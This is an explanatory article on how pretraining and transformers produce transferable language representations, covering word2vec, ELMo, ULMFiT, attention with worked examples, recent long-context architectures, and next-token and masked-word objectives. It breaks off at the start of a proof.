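# How transformers and language-model pretraining produce representations that transfer by fine-tuning

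## What are general-purpose language representations, and what came before transformers?

A language representation is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes for a word or passage, for use in further computations. A representation is general-purpose when it serves many tasks, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or finding the answer to a question in an encyclopedia article. Since 2018, the usual way to get one has been to train a transformer, a kind of neural network, to predict words in a very large body of text, and then train it a little further on the task at hand. This two-step approach is older than the transformer. Between 2013 and early 2018, researchers tried it on simpler networks, with mixed results.

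Models are trained to predict words first because this uses unlabelled text, which exists in enormous quantities. Labelled text is harder to produce, since someone has to read a review before labelling it "positive". Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), gave this imbalance as their reason for building GPT, OpenAI's pretrained transformer.

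### Learning to classify a film review

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, used a collection of reviews from the film site IMDb that makes a good running example. The collection has 25,000 training reviews labeled positive or negative, 50,000 unlabeled reviews, and 25,000 test reviews. The average review is 241 words long.

A network for this task first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Layers of arithmetic combine those vectors into one that represents the whole review, and a last layer turns that into a probability that the review is positive. All the numbers that training can adjust, the token vectors among them, are the network's parameters, or weights. They start out random. For each labelled review, training computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is −log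 p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label: about 0.01 if p is 0.99, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the loss, ∇J for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

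A model that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the labels, including that "dreadful" resembles "awful" and that "not" can reverse the meaning of what follows it. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 25,000 labels carry at most 25,000 bits. The unlabelled reviews contain about 12 million words, and a model can practise predicting each one because the text already contains the correct answer.

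Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words in such unlabelled text. The downstream task is the one people want the model for, in this case sorting reviews. Fine-tuning continues training on the downstream task's labelled examples, starting from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones.

### One vector per word

The first widely used pretrained representations were of single words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues developed word2vec at Google and described it in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). It has two versions. One averages the vectors of the four words before and the four words after a gap and predicts the missing word from the average. The other, skip-gram, uses a single word to predict its neighbours up to ten places away, sampling the distant ones less often. Words that appear in similar surroundings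 end up with similar vectors, because similar vectors yield similar predictions.

Mikolov and colleagues left out the hidden layer that earlier neural language models had, which made training fast enough to process 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The vectors also supported arithmetic on words: subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On a test of nearly 20,000 such analogies, where only the exact word counts as right, skip-gram vectors scored 55% on questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 59% on those about grammar. Vectors of the same length from an older recurrent language model, trained on the same text, scored 9% and 36%. GloVe, a 2014 method that builds vectors from counts of which words occur together, became the other common choice.

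With pretrained word vectors, a film-review classifier's lookup table no longer starts at random. The layers above it still do, and they have to learn what "not at all as bad as people say" means. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) noted that word vectors ignore word order and that combining "Air" with "Canada" does not produce the meaning of "Air Canada". To address this, they found common phrases and gave each its own vector.

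Word2vec and GloVe assign each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. Google Research's *Open Sourcing BERT* gives the example of "bank", which has the same vector in "bank account" as in "bank of the river". Devlin's *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models* uses both meanings in one phrase, "open a bank account on the river bank". To tell them apart, a model has to compute the vector from the surrounding words each time the word appears.

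### Pretraining the whole network

Dai and Le did this with a recurrent network, which takes in a text one token at a time and after each token updates a vector called the hidden state. They used the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a variant with gates that help the state hold on to information for longer. They tried two pretraining objectives. The first was language modelling, which breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions:

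p(t₁, …, t_N) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · … · p(t_N | t₁, …, t_{N−1})

The loss is again −log p, summed over the tokens, with each next word serving as the label. The second objective was autoencoding, in which the network processes the whole review and is trained to reproduce it from the final hidden state. In both cases, Dai and Le copied the token vectors and recurrent weights into a classifier and fine-tuned all of them on the labelled reviews.

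On IMDb, an LSTM with random initialization misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews. Starting from word2vec vectors reduced the error rate to 10.00%, and autoencoder pretraining reduced it to 7.24%. For language-model pretraining, Dai and Le report 7.64% in their results table and 8.98% in the text, both better than word vectors alone. A fair part of the gain came from making a hard-to-train network train properly. The randomly initialized LSTM was a poor baseline, since its training became unstable when Dai and Le enlarged the hidden state, and the best earlier method, which used no recurrent network, already had an error rate of 7.42%.

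Dai and Le's second set of reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes, has only about 10,700 reviews, most of them a sentence long. Pretraining on that set alone did not help. The error rate was 20.3% with the autoencoder and 21.7% with the language model, compared with 20.3% from a random start. Word2vec vectors trained on Google News did no better, at 20.5%. When they added 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon to the autoencoder's pretraining, the error rate fell to 16.7%. So a lot of text helped, at least when it was the same kind of text as the task.

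It was doubtful whether anything above the word vectors would transfer to a different kind of task. In *How Transferable are Neural Networks in NLP Applications?*, Mou, Meng and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM on 550,000 labelled sentiment examples and transferred its layers to two smaller tasks. On another sentiment task, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.4%. On sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for (a place, a number), accuracy went from 90.8% to 90.4%, and it fell to 55.6% when the transferred layers stayed fixed. Mou and colleagues called the outcome "rather frustrating". Transferring only the word vectors did help on the question task, raising accuracy to 93.2%.

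But the negative result came from pretraining on sentiment labels. A network trained only to separate praise from complaint isn't penalized for losing the difference between a question about a place and one about a number. Next-word prediction penalizes many more such losses, since almost anything about a sentence can affect what follows. The result was therefore evidence against sentiment labels as a source of general representations, but it left open whether word prediction could produce them.

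### Frozen features: ELMo

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) named the two ways to use a pretrained network. In the feature-based approach, the pretrained weights stay frozen, and the network's output becomes an extra input to a separate network built for the task. In the fine-tuning approach, the pretrained network becomes the task network, with a few new parameters on top, and training continues to update its weights. The best-known examples of the two approaches appeared within weeks of each other in early 2018.

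The feature-based one was ELMo, short for Embeddings from Language Models, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, built from a pair of two-layer LSTM language models. One runs forwards and predicts the next token, the other runs backwards and predicts the previous one, and both trained on about 30 million sentences. Each token in a sentence thus gets three vectors: one from the token alone, and one from each LSTM layer, with the forward and backward states side by side. ELMo blends them:

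ELMo_k = γ · (s₀h_{k,0} + s₁h_{k,1} + s₂h_{k,2})

Here h_{k,j} is the vector for token k at layer j. The weights s are positive and sum to one, and γ scales the result. Each downstream task has its own s and γ, which are the only numbers in the formula adjusted by training on the task's labels.

The LSTM's vectors separate the meanings of a word. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "play" are words like "playing", "game" and "football". In the LSTM, "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder is closest to "play" in another sentence about sporting skill, and "play" in a sentence about Broadway is closest to "play" in a sentence about actors and their roles.

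Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing systems for six tasks and improved results on all of them. Accuracy at sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment rose from 51.4% to 54.7%. On the task of identifying who did what to whom, a system with ELMo trained on 1% of the labelled examples did about as well as one without ELMo trained on 10%.

Before freezing the language model, Peters and colleagues in most cases trained it for one pass over the task's own text, ignoring the labels. This added 0.6 points on a sentence-inference task and made almost no difference on film reviews. A larger drawback was that every task still needed its own purpose-built network, most of it trained from scratch.

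### Fine-tuning everything: ULMFiT

In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) instead fine-tuned the language model, using a method they named ULMFiT. They thought fine-tuning a language model was a sound idea that people had been carrying out badly. Too much training on a small labelled set erases what the model learned in pretraining, which is known as catastrophic forgetting, while too little leaves the model poorly adapted.

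Their recipe has three stages:

1. Train a three-layer LSTM as a language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue the same word-prediction training on the text of the downstream task, such as film reviews, without labels.
3. Add a small classifier on top and train with labels, starting with only the last layer free to change and unfreezing one more layer after each pass through the data.

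Lower layers also get smaller steps, on the theory that they hold more general knowledge. Each layer's learning rate is that of the layer above divided by 2.6. All the learning rates rise briefly and then decline slowly.

On IMDb, ULMFiT cut the test error to 4.6%, against 5.9% for the best earlier systems. With 100 labelled reviews it matched a network that had trained from scratch on ten times as many, and when it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, on a hundred times as many. Howard and Ruder also varied the third stage while keeping the rest, and measured errors on held-out data for IMDb, for TREC-6 (5,500 short questions to sort by type) and for AG (120,000 news items to sort by topic):

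| Training of the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network from scratch | 9.93% | 13.36% | 6.81% |
| Last layer only | 6.49% | 16.09% | 8.38% |
| All layers at once | 6.87% | 6.86% | 5.81% |
| Staged unfreezing with both learning-rate rules | 5.00% | 5.69% | 5.38% |

Training only the last layer is similar to using frozen features. It worked tolerably on film reviews but did worse than no pretraining on the other two datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers beat training from scratch on all three, so most of the improvement did not depend on the elaborate schedule, though the schedule helped on each.

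General pretraining on Wikipedia mattered most when the task had little text of its own. On IMDb, skipping it raised the error only from 5.00% to 5.63%, while skipping the second stage, training on the review text, raised it to 6.99%. On the small TREC-6 dataset, the error was higher without Wikipedia (10.67%) than without the second stage (6.38%).

### Testing for generality

ULMFiT was tested only on text classification, which is weak support for calling it "universal". Showing that a method is general requires different kinds of tests, and a few of these recur throughout the research on transformers.

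In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine English tasks into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, with training sets ranging from 634 to about 393,000 examples. They included small training sets to favour models that use knowledge learned elsewhere. In SST-2, one of the nine tasks, the model must decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, the largest, it must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. RTE is a similar task with two possible answers instead of three and only 2,500 training examples. SQuAD, a separate benchmark, has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, and the model must mark the part of the passage that answers each one. GSM8K, which came later, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve.

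### Two open questions in 2018

Radford and colleagues named two questions that were unsettled when they began work on GPT. One was which training objective produces representations that transfer. Language modelling, machine translation and judging whether sentences belong together had each performed best on some tasks. Even within Dai and Le's experiments, the autoencoder did better on IMDb, while the language model was slightly better at classifying newsgroup messages, with an error rate of 15.3% against 15.6%. ELMo's results favoured language modelling over translation. ELMo added 4.7 points to one SQuAD system, while vectors from a translation network had added 1.8 to a different system.

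Researchers also had to decide how to transfer the representations to new tasks. ELMo required a separate architecture for each task, ULMFiT required an intricate training schedule, and other researchers had added a second objective alongside the task's own. GPT and BERT, Google's pretrained transformer of the same year, both add a small output layer and fine-tune every parameter. GPT was pretrained to predict the next token, while BERT was pretrained mainly to recover hidden ones.

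## How does attention compute a word's vector from its context?

GPT and BERT are both transformers, a kind of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Earlier translation systems passed a recurrent hidden state from word to word. A transformer instead keeps a separate vector for every token. Its layers use attention to mix information from the other vectors into each one, so "bank" can end up with different vectors in "the river bank" and "the savings bank".

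### Token and position vectors

The model still starts with a lookup table. GPT has about 40,000 tokens in its vocabulary, each with a vector of 768 numbers, and at this stage "bank" has the same vector in every sentence.

Plain attention ignores word order. If it had only these vectors to work with, "dog" would get the same result in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The model therefore adds a second vector to each token's, one that depends only on the token's position. Radford and colleagues trained such a vector for each of the 512 positions in GPT's input. Vaswani and colleagues instead took fixed values from sine and cosine waves of many lengths, hoping that these would carry over to sentences longer than any in training. When they tried trained position vectors, quality on English-to-German translation hardly moved: 25.7 BLEU against 25.8. (BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100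 by its overlap with human translations.)

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector x by three matrices of trained weights. This gives three new vectors, the token's query, key and value:

q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V

Attention uses queries and keys to compute how much one token takes from another, and the values contain the information it takes. To update "bank", the layer computes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each token in the text, including its own. (A dot product multiplies matching components and adds the results.) It divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of components in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The output is the weighted average of the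 values.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits into one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here is the calculation for "bank" in "the river bank", with vectors of two components (so √d is 1.41) and a query of (1, 1):

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
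|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 | (1, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 | (0, 1) |

The output is 0.14 × (0, 0) + 0.58 × (1, 0) + 0.28 × (0, 1), or about (0.58, 0.28). More than half of the weight is on "river".

If "savings" replaces "river" and has the same key but a value of (−1, 0), the attention weights stay the same and the output becomes (−0.58, 0.28). The same word, with the same starting vector, now has a different output because its neighbour changed. In a trained model, the key for "savings" would also differ from the key for "river", so the weights would change too.

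The model computes the attention weights 0.14, 0.58 and 0.28 anew for each text, so they are not parameters. Training adjusts only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Word2vec stored one fixed vector per word, whereas a transformer uses these matrices to compute a word's vector from its context, even in phrases that never occurred in its training text.

Dividing by √d matters when vectors are long. If the components of a query and a key vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 components, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, its standard deviation is 8. Two scores that are 8 apart give attention weights in a ratio of e⁸, or nearly 3,000 to 1. Softmax is almost flat in that region, so small changes in the scores barely change the loss, and the gradients used in training are small. After division by √64, the same two scores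 are 1 apart, and the ratio is 2.7 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these small gradients were why unscaled dot products had done badly in earlier work, but they didn't test this separately.

### Several heads

A verb relates differently to its subject and its object, but one set of attention weights yields a single average that merges the two relationships. Transformers therefore run several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices.

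The translation model had eight heads. Each one reduced the 512-number token vectors to queries, keys and values of 64 numbers, so all eight together took about as much computation as one full-width head. The layer then joined the eight outputs end to end and multiplied them by a fourth trained matrix, W_O, to combine them into one vector of 512 numbers.

With the amount of computation held constant, a model with one head scored 24.9 BLEU, one with eight heads scored 25.8, and one with thirty-two scored 25.4. Several heads therefore help, though the single-head model was only 0.9 BLEU below the best. Vaswani and colleagues also visualized what individual heads had learned. In the fifth of the six layers, many heads connect "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and two others appear to connect "its" to the thing it refers to. These examples are hand-picked,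 but the model learned such relations from training on translation, without labels for them.

### The rest of a layer

The layer adds attention's output to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector, which is called a residual connection. If "bank" enters the layer as (0, 1), it leaves the attention step as (0.58, 1.28) beside "river" and (−0.58, 1.28) beside "savings". Each later step adds to the vector in the same way, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Information about the original word therefore stays in its vector unless a later step cancels it.

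Next comes a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector by itself, with the same weights at every position:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ expands the vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in GPT's case. The max sets negative numbers to zero (GPT uses a smoother curve of similar shape), and W₂ shrinks the result back to 768. Setting negatives to zero allows an expanded number to affect the output in one context and not in another. Suppose one of the expanded numbers is the first component of the input. It is 0.58 for the river bank and 0 for the savings bank, so it contributes to W₂'s output only for the river bank. The layer then adds the feed-forward output to the residual stream too.

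After each addition, layer normalisation rescales the components of the vector to a standard mean and spread, which keeps the numbers from growing out of control as layers pile up. (Two components are too few for this to make sense, so the example leaves it out.)

Nearly all of a layer's parameters are in six matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in attention, counting all heads together, and W₁ and W₂ in the feed-forward network. In GPT, the four attention matrices have about 2.4 million parameters per layer and the two feed-forward matrices have about 4.7 million. About two thirds of each layer's parameters are therefore in the feed-forward network, which does not compare tokens with each other.

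A transformer stacks such layers, with six in each half of the translation model and twelve in GPT. Stacking lets one word affect another through a third. In "the muddy river bank", the first layer can add information from "muddy" to the vector for "river", and the second can add information from that updated vector to the one for "bank". Translation quality rose from 23.7 BLEU with two layers to 25.3 with four and 25.8 with six, then fell to 25.5 with eight. The deeper models also had more parameters, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

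GPT computes the dot product of a token's final vector with every vector in its lookup table, and softmax turns these dot products into a probability for each possible next token.

### Which tokens can attend to which

In the example, "river" came before "bank". When it comes after, as in "bank of the river", whether it can affect the vector for "bank" depends on the model's mask, the rule for which tokens may attend to which.

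In a bidirectional model, a word can also attend to the words after it. If "of" and "the" both have keys and values of (0, 0), and the other vectors are unchanged, the attention weights for "bank" are 0.51 on "river" and 0.25 on itself, and the output is (0.51, 0.25), which is close to the result for "the river bank".

A causal model lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. It sets the scores for later tokens to −∞ before the softmax, which gives them zero weight because the exponential of −∞ is zero. In "bank of the river", the word "bank" can therefore attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and its output is (0, 1), the same as in "bank of England". Adding layers doesn't change this, because the first token can attend only to itself at every layer.

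The information is still available at later positions, because the vectors for "river" and every token after it can draw on "bank". People who want one vector for a whole passage from a causal model therefore usually take the last token's, as Radford and colleagues did for classification with GPT.

Next-token prediction requires this limitation. Without the mask, each token could attend to the word the model is supposed to predict from it, and the model would learn only to copy. BERT's tokens attend in both directions, so its training has to hide some of them.

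The translation model used both kinds of mask. Its bidirectional encoder processed the whole source sentence, and its causal decoder produced the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer had an extra attention step that took queries from the translation and keys and values from the source. BERT uses only an encoder, and GPT uses only a decoder.

### Why the design suits transfer

Nothing in this network is specific to translation, or to any other task. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write a pretrained model as a single function,

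o = g_θ(x₀, x₁, …, x_m)

in which the x's are input tokens (the first is a special start symbol), θ stands for the parameters, and the output o is either a set of word probabilities or a sequence of vectors. Any task that can take the form of a token sequence can go through the same function with the same parameters. To judge whether one sentence entails another, for example, Radford and colleagues joined the two into one sequence with a separator token between them. Words of the second sentence can then attend directly to words of the first. With ELMo, by contrast, any comparison of two sentences took place in the task's own network, in layers without pretraining.

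Vaswani and colleagues saw an early sign of this breadth when they trained a four-layer transformer to produce the grammatical structure of sentences, using about 40,000 examples and almost no tuning for the new task. It scored 91.3 on the standard measure, compared with 91.7 for the best earlier system trained on the same data, which was built for grammar. Their model started from random weights, so the result showed that the architecture was flexible but did not show that representations learned on one task help with another.

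The second advantage is that the last word of a text can attend to the first in a single step, however far apart they are. In a recurrent network, information from the first word has to persist through an update at every later word, or 240 updates in an IMDb review of average length. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn, and Radford and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing a transformer over the LSTMs used by Dai and Le and in ULMFiT. This argument from the network's structure is plausible, but measuring how much the shorter paths contributed to GPT's results requires direct comparisons with other architectures.

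Training speed may have mattered more. A recurrent network can't compute its state at the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. A transformer layer processes all positions at once using a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do efficiently. Because of the causal mask, one pass over a 512-token passage also produces a next-token prediction at every position, and each prediction contributes to the loss. Generating new text is still sequential, since each new token depends on the one before. The smaller of the two translation models trained in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. It scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German, against 24.6 for Google's recurrent system, with about a seventh of the computation. The supply of text for pretraining is nearly unlimited, so a network that processes text faster can learn from more of it.

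### The cost of long texts

Attention compares every token's query with every token's key, so a text of n tokens needs n² scores in each head of each layer, and doubling its length quadruples the number of scores. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations, where d is now the length of the token vectors, and that a recurrent layer takes on the order of nd². Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have components. This was true of single sentences in 2017, when the vectors had 512 components.

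It is far from true now. For GPT's 512-token input, each head in each layer computes about 262,000 scores, and the mask discards almost half of them. Several current models accept a million tokens, about 2,000 times as many, which would require a trillion scores per head and layer.

Attention also takes up memory when a model generates text. Under a causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the model can store them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and the model has to read all of it to process each new one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls attention's quadratic growth in computation a "prohibitive bottleneck" for very long texts and long chains of reasoning.

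Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested letting each token attend only to a neighbourhood of r tokens. Computation then grows in proportion to the sequence length n, but information from further away has to travel through several layers.

### What current models have changed

The machine-learning writer Raschka remarked in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* on how similar the models of 2024 and 2025 still were in structure to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Most of the later changes are meant to reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts.

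Rotary encoding has largely replaced position vectors. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. Some models now use position encoding in only some layers or not at all. Marin 535B-A23B, which finished pretraining in November 2026, applies rotary encoding to half of the components in its short-range attention layers and uses none in its long-range ones, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has no position encoding in any layer. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) reported knowing of no earlier model near the frontier that omitted it entirely. Even without position encoding, word order affects which tokens each one can draw on, because a causal mask hides later tokens.

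Attention itself now has several cheaper forms:

- In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the cache. In Marin's model, four heads share a set in the short-range layers and eight in the long-range ones.
- In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to recent tokens, much as Vaswani and colleagues had proposed. Three of every four layers in Marin's model have a window of 2,048 tokens.
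- In compressed sparse attention, used in DeepSeek-V4, the model merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. A cheap scoring step picks out the most relevant entries, and full attention covers only those, plus a window of recent tokens left uncompressed. DeepSeek-V4 alternates this with layers that compress far more heavily and skip the selection. With a million tokens of input, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% of the cache.

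Some models also modify softmax slightly. Standard softmax weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant to a head, and in many models much of the weight then goes to the first token. DeepSeek-V4 adds a trained number to the softmax denominator, so the weights can add up to less than one. Another remedy is a gate, computed from the input, that scales down the head's output. In one comparison reported in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

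Many large models also split the feed-forward network into smaller networks, called experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. The layer can then hold many more parameters without more computation per token. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model with 896 experts, 16 of which process each token. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

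Newer models change even the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 widens it into several parallel streams, and Kimi K3 lets a layer attend to the outputs of earlier layers instead of taking only their sum. According to Raschka, Kimi's version takes about 4% more training computation and gives a small but consistent improvement.

The largest departure is in how the models mix tokens. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced softmax attention with Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent design related to the LSTM. It carries a fixed-size state along the text and has a forget gate, and its computation per token doesn't grow with the text's length. The other 24 layers kept softmax attention over the whole text. Raschka notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses sparse attention in those 24 layers. Still, both models, like DeepSeek's and Marin's, look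 up a vector for each token and pass it through a stack of layers that alternate between mixing tokens and processing each one separately. They also keep at least some layers that use a token's query to select among individual earlier tokens or small groups of them.

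## What does predicting next or missing words make a model learn?

GPT is pretrained to predict the next token (causal language modelling), and BERT is pretrained mainly to predict masked tokens (masked language modelling). Neither objective uses labels for tasks such as sentiment classification or entailment, yet training on either one produces vectors that help with them.

### The two losses

For a text of N tokens t₁, …, t_N, the next-token loss is the average of −log p over all positions:

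L_next = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Masked-token prediction picks a set M of positions, alters the text there, and averages over those positions only:

L_mask = −(1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} log p(tᵢ | altered text)

Take the sentence "The acting was dreadful." With invented probabilities, and the full stop as a token of its own, the next-token loss works out as follows:

| Token to predict | Context | Probability | −log p |
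|---|---|---|---|
| The | (start of text) | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| acting | The | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| was | The acting | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| dreadful | The acting was | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| . | The acting was dreadful | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The average loss is 3.05. For masked-token prediction, suppose "acting" is hidden and the model sees "The ___ was dreadful." If it gives "acting" a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00, and the other four tokens don't count toward it. The words after the gap helped, since the probability of "acting" was only 0.002 when the model saw just "The".

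Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. The example sentence has a perplexity of e^3.05, or about 21, the same as if the model had given equal probability to 21 tokens at every position. Radford and colleagues reported a perplexity of 18.4 for GPT on its training corpus of over 7,000 unpublished books. That is an average loss of about 2.9 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of −log p with natural logarithms. Giving equal probability to all of GPT's roughly 40,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.6 nats. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split the same text into the same tokens.

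No model can reach a loss of zero, because many different words can follow "The acting was". Let p\* stand for the true probabilities, meaning how often each token really follows a given context. The expected loss then has two parts:

expected loss = entropy of p\* + KL(p\*, p)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and no model can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's excess loss, ε, and is zero only when the model's probabilities p equal p\*. Training therefore pushes the model towards the right probability for every possible continuation of every context, and most theories of transfer start from this fact.

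### How BERT hides words

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT to predict the tokens at a random 15% of the positions in each text. Because BERT's bidirectional attention would otherwise let it see those tokens, they replaced 80% of them with a mask token, which marks a missing word, and 10% with a random token. They left the remaining 10% unchanged.

BERT uses this mixed recipe because mask tokens never occur in fine-tuning. If BERT had to predict words only at mask tokens, it could learn to compute useful vectors for those tokens but not for ordinary words, which are all that a film review contains in fine-tuning. With the mixed recipe, BERT might have to predict the original word at any position, and the ordinary word it sees there might be wrong, so each word's vector has to reflect whether the word fits the context.

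In a 512-token text, masked-word training predicts about 77 tokens. It replaces 61 of them with a mask token and 8 with a random token, and leaves 8 unchanged. Next-token training predicts nearly all 512. Masking yields about a seventh as many predictions from the same text, but each can use the words on both sides. Only experiments can show whether the number of predictions or the two-sided context matters more for the representations.

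Devlin and colleagues added a second objective, next-sentence prediction. BERT received two passages and had to classify the second as either the true continuation of the first or a random passage from the corpus. Each case made up half of the examples. The final model classified 97–98% of the pairs correctly.

Later models varied the masking idea. Google's T5 (2019) used span corruption, which replaces a run of several tokens with one marker and trains a decoder to generate the missing run. The example sentence might become "The ___ dreadful.", with "acting was" as the target. ELECTRA (2020) introduced replaced-token detection, in which a small network fills the masked positions with plausible guesses, producing, for example, "The film was dreadful." The main network then classifies every token as original or replaced. It is trained on its predictions at all 512 positions, but each prediction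 is only a binary choice.

### What good predictions require

Filling in a blank well can take several kinds of knowledge:

- "The reviews of the film ___ harsh." The answer is "were", although the nearest noun is singular, so the model needs grammar.
- "Maria lent Tom her bicycle, and on Friday he gave it back to ___." The model has to keep track of who owns the bicycle.
- "Oslo is the capital of ___." This one takes a fact.
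- "I looked at my watch four times in the first half hour. The film was ___." No word in the first sentence is negative by itself, but the reviewer was clearly bored.

A model that predicts some form of "to be" in the first blank but can't distinguish singular from plural might give "was" and "were" probabilities of 0.45 each, for a loss of 0.80 nats. One that identifies the subject might give "were" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. This reduces the loss by 0.69 nats at every blank of this kind, and verbs are common, so training strongly favours learning grammar. Information that rarely affects the wording of a text reduces the loss only slightly, and a model may never learn it.

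The last step of the network also affects the form this information takes. Since GPT's score for a token w is the dot product of the final vector h with the token's own vector e_w, the softmax gives

log [p(good) / p(bad)] = h · (e_good − e_bad)

If the model correctly predicts "good" after some reviews and "bad" after others, a single fixed direction in its final vectors separates the two kinds of review. The model learns this direction without any sentiment labels, and a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a vector's components, can use it.

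### GPT before fine-tuning

Radford and colleagues suspected that language models learn to perform many tasks because doing so improves their predictions. To test this, they turned four tasks into comparisons of probabilities that the pretrained GPT could carry out without any fine-tuning:

- For sentiment in SST-2, they added the word "very" to each film-review sentence and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the likelier next word.
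- For grammar, they checked whether a sentence's average log-probability per token exceeded a threshold.
- For reading questions from school exams, they took the answer with the highest average log-probability, given the passage and the question.
- For ambiguous pronouns, they put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and compared how probable the rest of the sentence became.

They repeated the tests throughout pretraining, and the scores rose steadily. Since the model had seen no task labels, word prediction must have produced the improvement. An LSTM trained the same way had more erratic scores. The tests are crude, and few reviewers end a review with "very positive," so the scores probably understate what the model's vectors contain. The tests also don't show why lower prediction loss should lead to better classification.

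### A film review as sentence completion

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, explained mathematically why language models help with text classification. Suppose someone knows the true next-word probabilities p\* after any text and wants to classify a film review as positive or negative. They could add "This movie is" to the review and compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "good" and "boring". This works better than comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" straight after the review, where both are rare and most of the probability goes to words that begin a new sentence, like "The".

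This amounts to a linear classifier on p\*. Each word w gets a weight v(w), which is positive for "good", negative for "boring" and zero for words that carry no opinion. The score is the sum of v(w)p\*(w), and the review is classified as favourable if the score is positive. Saunshi and colleagues call a task (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, solves it with an average classification loss of at most τ. One such loss is the hinge loss, which is zero when the score is at least 1 in the correct direction and grows as the score falls further below that.

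B depends on how probable the words that distinguish the classes are. Suppose that after a favourable review and the prompt, positive adjectives have a total probability of 0.4 and negative ones 0.1. Weights of +1 and −1 give a score of 0.3, so a score of 1 requires weights of about ±3.3. Without the prompt, the probabilities might be 0.004 and 0.001, and the same score would require weights of about ±333.

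A real model has only an approximation p. The theorem is that if its excess loss is at most ε, a linear classifier on p achieves

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here γ measures how well the pretraining text covers the task. It is 1 if the two have the same distribution and 0.001 if the reviews make up a thousandth of the pretraining text. The proof takes four steps:

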